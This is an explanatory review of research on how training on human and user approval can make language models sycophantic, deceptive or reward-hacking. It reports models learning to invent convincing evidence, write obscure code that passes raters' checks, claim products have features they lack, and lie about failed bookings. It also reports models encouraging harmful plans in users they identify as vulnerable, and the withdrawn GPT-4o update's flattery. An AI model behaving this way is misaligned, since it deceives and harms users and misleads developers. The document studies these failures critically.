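Shapira and colleagues define labeller bias using pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. The bias is the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. A positive labeller bias therefore produces more sycophancy under weak optimisation, as long as the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

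Win rates can misidentify which kind of answer the reward favours. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

People's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward difference can then have the opposite sign to the labeller bias. In an invented example with four answers and inconsistent preferences, Shapira and colleagues get a labeller bias of +0.32 but a reward difference of −0.07. They prove that the signs match if the bias is larger than ε / [δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and a bias of 0.41,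 the signs are guaranteed to match if the average error is no more than about 3.6 percentage points.

They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. They did not test this, but it fits the finding that Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with wrong moral claims much more than annotators did.

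### What the mathematics leaves out

The derivation assumes a reward model with unlimited data and the capacity to fit any pattern of scores. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and can adjust the responses to each prompt independently. Real training usually stops earlier, which would reduce the change in behaviour. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so agreement learned on one topic could spread to another where the model never agreed before, which the formula for a single prompt rules out.

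The formula also gives only the end point of training, not the path to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models and did not measure human raters' bias. They introduced bias through prompts based on a public set of factual questions, drawn mainly from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

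For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across question sets and reward models. If agreement had no effect on the score, the share would be about half, so these models had learned to score correcting answers somewhat higher, though not reliably.

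The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might score the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user's guess is correct, and it is unclear whether prompts from that template count towards the 30–40%.

They then sorted the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this result, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The new finding is that a reward difference measured on one model's answers predicted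 the direction of change in another's.

A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from only one pair of models and other features of the training could have caused the increase.

### Training on biased votes

A more complete test trains a model on biased votes and then measures that model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran such tests in *BA-DPO* using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its objective has the same reweighted optimum.

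In one test, every answer ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the answers with a planted bias, averaging about 1.0 in log-odds, towards names of one gender and one racial group. Before DPO, the models chose each kind of name about half the time. After DPO, models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters both chose the favoured kind 96–99% of the time.

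The reweighting formula gives a β of roughly 3 to 7 for these shifts, depending on the model and the kind of name. With β in that range, the behaviour that started at 20% would rise to between 46% and 81%. These figures may be too high for subtler behaviours, because a name at the end of an answer is an easy feature to learn.

Ferrara and colleagues also used real votes from MultiPref, with 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. Longer answers and formatted answers had almost the same advantage in these votes (0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds), but DPO changed length and formatting very differently.

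| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, smaller model | 289 tokens | 385 tokens |
| Average length, larger model | 310 tokens | 378 tokens |
| Answers with formatting, smaller model | 58% | 62% |
| Answers with formatting, larger model | 56% | 57% |

The changes in formatting could be due to chance, so the size of a bias in the votes is a poor guide to how much a behaviour will change. One reason may be that the researchers adjusted the formatting rate for length, which excludes any formatting that came with longer answers. Another may be the factor p(1 − p), which is zero for any prompt where the starting model always or never formats its answers. If every prompt were like this, the model could still have an average formatting rate of 58%, but training would have nothing to reweight. Length, by contrast, varies on almost every prompt. Nobody has tested this second explanation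 on these data.

Some of the added length may also have been useful, but the votes don't show how much. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward for a feature, and subtracting it from every annotator's bias towards that feature, doesn't change the predicted votes. Votes can therefore show that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but not whether all the annotators overvalue length or long answers are better.

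### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the 20% example, λ is ln(1.5), exactly the bonus that the biased votes created, and the share stays at 20%. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the model with the least divergence from the result of ordinary training. It does not remove sycophancy that was there at the start.

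To apply the penalty during training, a detector must determine whether the user's claim is false and whether the answer endorses it. Implicit agreement is hard to detect, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

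Ferrara and colleagues correct annotators' votes for bias. Their method estimates how much annotators favour a specified feature and attributes that part of their choices to bias. It removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the increase in response length. Because the votes aren't enough to determine how much of a shared preference is bias, the method by default keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model's responses.

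Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The covariance formula allows for this because a penalty on one feature changes the weights of all the answers that have it, and those answers also differ from the rest in other ways. Long answers may contain more hedges, for instance, so a length penalty could also make hedges rarer.

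Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To find out, developers have to examine what the model writes after training. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it.

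### Over-optimisation

A reward model can also make mistakes that its raters did not. The best-known measurements of the harm this causes are in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

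The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N sampling
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

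The two main suggested causes are random errors in the small reward model and answers unlike those in its training data. The random errors waste some of the optimisation, which slows the rise in gold score but cannot reverse it. The fall in gold score probably comes from the second cause. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

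*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation in its experiments and may have made it worse.

More comparisons raise the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, achieving the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take a total of about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm, which fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, would reduce that total to 150 million.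 Growth was also slow when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

Recent training can still have large side effects. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during reinforcement learning. A modified method raised its score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average length of only 1,178 tokens, so the model could improve without writing more. As with hedging, the reward model may have favoured length more strongly than human raters would.

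Limiting divergence gives little protection against a bias that comes from the raters. Raising the behaviour's frequency from 20% to 65.5% requires a divergence of only 0.49 if nothing else changes, which is about the same as the divergence from picking the best of three answers. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

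The gold-model experiments also leave out the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues treat the gold score as the truth, so their curves show how far a reward model departs from its labels, a gap that more labels reduce. If the labels came from people who favoured convincing wrong answers, the gold score would include the same bias and could keep rising while correctness fell.

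## Whether training on human approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct

To test this claim directly, researchers have to train a model on simulated human judgments and then ask people whether its answers are right, without telling them which version of the model they are reading. Wen and colleagues ran such a test in 2024. Other researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later inspection of the code found faults that weaken this conclusion considerably.

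### Two tasks and three rewards

One task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems that the model had to solve in Python.

Both starting models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first taught them the tasks, using 531 example arguments and 2,148 example programs. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

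- **Questions, task-specific reward:** a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues.
- **Questions, general reward:** a reward model that had learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons.
- **Programs:** a reward for passing the two simplest tests, the stand-in for human raters described earlier.

Thirty-five people from Upwork, a freelancing site, judged the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had first hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, then dropped 10 from each group in a trial round, for reasons such as agreeing with every argument or seeming to submit ChatGPT's work.

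Raters had three minutes and the full passage to judge the answer to each question, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They rated their confidence that the output was correct in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they probably had more reason to check than most annotators do.

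### Where the extra approval went

Raters approved more outputs after training in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points with the general reward, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
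| Approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Wrong and approved, as a share of all outputs (points) | +10.8 | +9.3 | +14.4 |
| Right and approved, as a share of all outputs (points) | −4.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The calculation works because approving a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right one raises approval but lowers the error rate. If *A* is the approval rate, *E* the error rate and *c* the share of outputs that are correct, then

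wrong and approved = (*A* + *E* − *c*) / 2

right and approved = (*A* − *E* + *c*) / 2

For the task-specific reward and the programs, the table assumes that *c* did not change. A one-point rise in correctness would shift half a point from the "wrong" row to the "right" row, which makes little difference. Essentially all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, raters also approved fewer of the right answers than before, and their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance.

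The false positive rates cover only the problems that both versions of a model got wrong. This comparison works well in the question task because each question has two options, so both versions defended the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. The sampling plan implies about 100 such problems per comparison, which gives each rise a margin of error of around 13 points. The rises of 18 to 24 points are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

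The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% for programs, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Raters didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

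### How the wrong outputs changed

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model added statistics to an argument about open-access journals, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The starting model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, whereas the trained model defended the same answer throughout. Its faulty reasoning was also subtler. With the trained model, raters were more likely to say they were 100% confident in a wrong answer.

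The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while the starting model's usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater recognized that it was wrong. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. Raters also tended to look first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

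Wen and colleagues tested an existing method for detecting bad programs from a model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance in their own experiment.

They also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge 160 of the same 250 problems per task. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. In the question task, though, nothing rewarded the model for arguing well, and raters often found its arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure", which could by itself keep the false positive rate low.

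### Faults in the training set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll repeated this work, intending to build on it, and noticed that the trained model chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, traces this behaviour to two faults in the question task.

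The training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When asked whether the shortened text was enough to answer each question, GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. It answered 92–95% of them correctly when given the whole story, so its judgment is probably fairly reliable.

If only 12–14% of questions are answerable, a model that gets all of those right and guesses the rest will score 56–57%. The starting model already scored about 52%, so it had about five points to gain. The true ceiling may have been a little higher, because GPT-4o counted a question as answerable only if the shortened text settled it beyond doubt, and weaker clues can still help. Even so, we can learn very little from the lack of improvement in correctness, since training could hardly have produced any.

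The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. A reward model in this position can learn which arguments sound right but can't check them against the story. It will give an invented quotation the same score as a real one that reads equally well.

The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for people to read. But the reward in this task did depend on what each program did, because it came from running the program on real tests.

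### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned score also rose.

This is good evidence that a model will learn to be right when it has the facts and its reward model can check them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary human raters. The repaired reward model was given the entire story, told which quotations were genuine, and asked whether the answer was correct. A rater with three minutes has much less information. Some of the 23-point gain may also come from ability the model already had. A model as capable as Llama 3.1 should do better than chance when given the whole story, so the starting accuracy of 49% was probably due to poor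 preparation for the task, which Chandna and colleagues acknowledge.

To separate the effect of the missing text from the other changes, they reran the new set-up with the stories cut and with no story for the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference in correctness between the repaired and original results.

They also report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, but they define reward hacking as a rising learned score with falling accuracy. The claim under test requires only that the score rise while accuracy stays flat. Their notes imply that the score also rose in this run. If so, the run shows much the same pattern that Wen and colleagues reported. Nobody showed the outputs to human raters, so we don't know whether the outputs had become more convincing.

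The re-examination also covers only one of the three rewards and includes no new human study. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether the newer model or the added reasoning mattered more. Each run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and they had little computing time. They say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

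### The original team's reply and what survives

The original team replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They argued that real raters have no time to check a long document, so a reward model without the document imitates them reasonably well. They added that the human judges in the earlier debate experiments couldn't read the whole story either, that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

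The argument about raters has some force, but it takes the analogy too far. The judges in the debate experiments had verified quotations to rely on. The raters in this study could search the passage for three minutes, and before training they judged 57–59% of the answers correctly. That accuracy is poor, but a reward model without the passage could match it only by judging plausibility. The argument also doesn't justify cutting the story for the model that had to answer, because the raters' lack of time is no reason to withhold facts from that model.

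Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. That is slightly unfair, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission and describes the set-up as standard practice.

The human results are still valid, because people accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained, whatever the reason it learned to write them. Arguments that scored well with a reward model that couldn't check facts also persuaded people who could. This is informative because outputs that exploit a reward model often look bad to human readers.

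The result for programs is the more solid of the two. The model was given most of the problems in full and the reward depended on what the code did, yet the false positive rate still rose by 18 points. However, the result is based on ten raters, and the test across raters was only just significant (p = 0.049).

The experiment does not support the conclusion that standard RLHF, given the information it would normally have, makes a model more convincing but no more correct. On the questions, it shows what training does when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth. No published study seems to have repeated the human evaluation with a repaired model.

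### When the model has the facts

In the closest later test with real people, the model could see the right answer, which avoids one of these faults. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants based on Llama models. In each scenario, the assistant saw a table of three products and their features. The customer wanted a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant about it. During training, another AI model played the customer and gave feedback either right after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met its needs.

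When feedback came immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customer's real benefit fell. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When feedback came after the outcome, satisfaction and real benefit both rose.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants, about 100 with each. The benefit score was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

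| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing. Yet they rated it as highly as the honest assistant until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings could not have told the two assistants apart.

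The equal ratings also mean that misleading people did little or nothing to raise the assistant's ratings. The difference of 0.05 has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so a modest advantage is possible, but the assistant didn't need to be dishonest to satisfy these customers. It had learned to mislead from a simulated customer, which may have responded more favorably to good news than real people did. The human study didn't include the assistant as it was before training, so it can't show whether training made the assistant more convincing to people.

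*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, helps explain what the assistant learned. It varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often one of the Llama models told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
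| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a product is equally likely to have the feature or lack it, and the assistant knows which. If the assistant said the product had the feature, a customer could be 88% sure of it before the assistant's training, but only 59% sure afterward.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. These estimates changed less than its claims did. The researchers conclude that the model's claims had stopped reflecting its knowledge of the products, more than that the knowledge itself had degraded. This conclusion relies on an AI model's classification of the claims and on the multiple-choice method, which is only a rough measure of belief. If they are right, training on approval can make a model's statements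 less accurate while leaving its knowledge mostly intact, and a test of knowledge would not detect the loss of accuracy.

Simulated audiences have produced a similar pattern in other settings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. All the models had instructions to stay truthful. As with the shopping assistants, the results depend on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

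### Training on simulated users

Companies can also train directly on the reactions of users rather than paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users who gave the model's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model, and repeatedly collected feedback and retrained it. Carroll is also one of the three researchers who re-examined the work of Wen and colleagues.

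| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about wanting to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

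The starting model showed these behaviours rarely or less strongly, except for some of the bad advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour became common within a few rounds, as expected from Shapira and colleagues' result that training amplifies whatever the reward favours.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for someone seeking help with a drug problem, so the researchers reduced the share of vulnerable users in these conversations to as little as 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved well with everyone else. It identified the vulnerable users from background details in the conversation, which in the main experiment implied that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the details did not imply this.

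Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training, which helped in some situations. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

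Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the trained models' bad behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained models scored no differently from the starting model. A test built from average prompts contains few of the cues that trigger this behaviour.

Because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues describe one of the four situations, the advice on risky actions, as unrealistic because users who took the risk always had a good experience. The study does show that training can produce these behaviours even when vulnerable users are rare, provided the model can recognise them. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

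### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a rare published account of training on the reactions of real users. People can attach a heart to a message from Meta's chatbot, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with two others trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety.

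They then gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, and each version received at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in how much weight training put on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is statistically significant but small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

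The rise in "bye" is a simple case of a model exploiting a pattern in ratings. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. Training therefore rewarded the model for saying goodbye, even though people were giving hearts for the conversation. The version that weighted hearts most sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

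The helpfulness score comes from a reward model that imitates annotators, so its fall does not prove that the answers became less correct, and Han and colleagues did not report a measure of factual accuracy. The results show that users' approval and annotators' predicted approval can move in opposite directions, even though the two scores generally rose and fell together before optimisation. The reward model that predicted hearts was accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. This accuracy did not prevent the goodbyes, because the model had learned a real pattern in users' behaviour.

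### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

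The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' clicks probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and calls the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

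Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

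Over the next two days, the company monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the older version on Monday. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, could now block a release even when user test results are good.

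In this case, a developer relied on user approval and was misled by it, but the case is a poor test of the wider claim about correctness. OpenAI did not report whether the model's factual accuracy changed, and it published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. It also described its explanation as an early assessment. The signal can still be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

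The favourable user tests are consistent with the earlier experiments in which people preferred affirming chatbots. But the update seems to have gone well past the usual level of flattery, and those experiments found no further gain beyond that level. Users may have liked the style in single answers but tired of it over several days, or a minority who enjoyed it may have clicked more often. It is unclear from OpenAI's accounts which explanation is correct.

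### Why annotators and users create different incentives

The most important difference is how much information the model has about the person rating it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about its annotator and can exploit only widely shared weaknesses, whereas a user's messages and stored memories reveal a good deal about that user.

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouraging a harmful plan gains one point of reward from a vulnerable user and loses one point from anyone else. A model that can't tell them apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging everyone, so training would suppress the behaviour. If the model could recognise the vulnerable users, it would gain an average of 0.02 points per conversation by encouraging only them, a small gain that no penalty in the reward would offset.

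A trick that works on annotators will tend to appear in answers to everyone, where other people can notice it, while a trick aimed at a few users can stay hidden from the developers' tests and from most of the public. Annotators who hold long conversations with the model are an exception, because they reveal their own tastes, much as users do.

The users who react are also a tiny and unrepresentative group. Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a few enthusiastic people can strongly influence what the reward model learns. Users' reactions can also conflict with safety, since people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of their data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

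Users could be better judges than annotators in one respect, because they find out what happens when they follow the advice. An annotator who approves a wrong repair never sees the machine break down. But users give most of their feedback before they see the outcome, and the shopping experiment suggests how much this timing can matter.

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover a mistake, but less when they never do, as with a flattering opinion of their novel. It may also reward much the same style as before if long-term satisfaction means continued use. In Meta's data, a ten-point increase in the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

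## How much a model could gain by exploiting rater errors

A model can gain from a bias in ratings only if the bias puts a worse answer ahead of the best answer the model could give. If raters misorder ten bad answers but still rate the best answer highest, the model gains nothing from their errors. The size of raters' errors is therefore only a starting point for estimating how much a model would gain by aiming for high ratings instead of good answers.

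For a single prompt, let R(y) be the average score that raters would give output y, on the Bradley–Terry scale. Let y₁ be the highest-scoring output that the model can produce, and y₂ the best output it can produce by the intended standard. If several outputs tie for best by that standard, y₂ is the one raters like most. Then

gain = average over training prompts of [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]

The gain can't be negative, because a model that maximizes ratings could always choose y₂ too. A prompt has an exploitable divergence when the gain is positive and the model can predict it.

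The rule for ties keeps differences in presentation from counting toward the gain. If a plain correct answer and a well-formatted one are equally good, the formatted one is among the best answers, so a model loses nothing by the intended standard when it chooses that one.

### Share, size, foresight and survival

The gain depends on how many prompts have a gap and how large the gaps are. It also depends on whether the model can tell where they are, and on whether they persist once developers have turned the ratings into a reward. If these four quantities are unrelated,

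average gain = share of prompts × size of gap × foresight × survival

Random errors add nothing to the gap, because they cancel out of the average score.

A model gains less from exploiting rater errors when it sometimes mispredicts what raters will prefer. Suppose it gives the worse answer whenever it predicts that raters will prefer it, its predictions are right a share q of the time, and a wrong prediction loses as much as a right one gains. It then gets q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, of the possible gain. If three out of four predictions are right, it gets half of the possible gain, and if it guesses and is right half the time, it gets none.

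The simple formula for PRISM ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, which would keep about a third of the gain. A stronger formula from Chen and colleagues added only 1.11 percentage points. But these figures measure how well the formulas predict one person's scores on one occasion, which are quite noisy. The gain depends on average scores, which are easier to predict, and a capable language model can probably use more information about an answer than the dozen text features in the formula.

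Survival can be less than one if the reward model fails to learn a bias, or if another part of the reward, such as a safety score or a test of correctness, counteracts it. It can exceed one if the reward model amplifies the bias. For example, reward models penalise hedging much more than human raters seem to.

How much a model could gain also depends on when the ratings are collected. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book on RLHF, that developers try to collect judgments on outputs from the current family of models, often over several rounds. Llama 2's data, for example, came in 14 batches. New rounds should correct mistakes that only the reward model makes, because raters see the outputs that exploit those mistakes and can rate them lower, but no number of rounds will correct the raters' own mistakes.

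The four quantities are probably related. A large error that most raters share is easier to foresee than a small one, and when the quantities rise together in this way, their product underestimates the gain.

### A wrong answer with attractive features

Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time when the two look alike, which is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that raters favor an answer with one appealing feature, such as a list, 60% of the time over an otherwise equal answer, and that each such feature independently multiplies the odds by 1.5. A wrong answer with one feature then has odds of 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 against a plain correct answer, so it wins 33% of the time. With three features, its odds are 1/3 × 1.5³ = 1.125, and it wins 53% of the time.

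| Features on the wrong answer | Wins against a plain correct answer | Wins against a correct answer with the same features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 43% | 25% |
| 3 | 53% | 25% |

The gain as defined above is zero here, because a model that can produce the correct answer does better by adding the same three features to it than by giving the wrong answer. The correct answer with these features will beat the plain correct answer 77% of the time and the wrong answer with the same features 75% of the time. Biases about style mostly reward changes in presentation.

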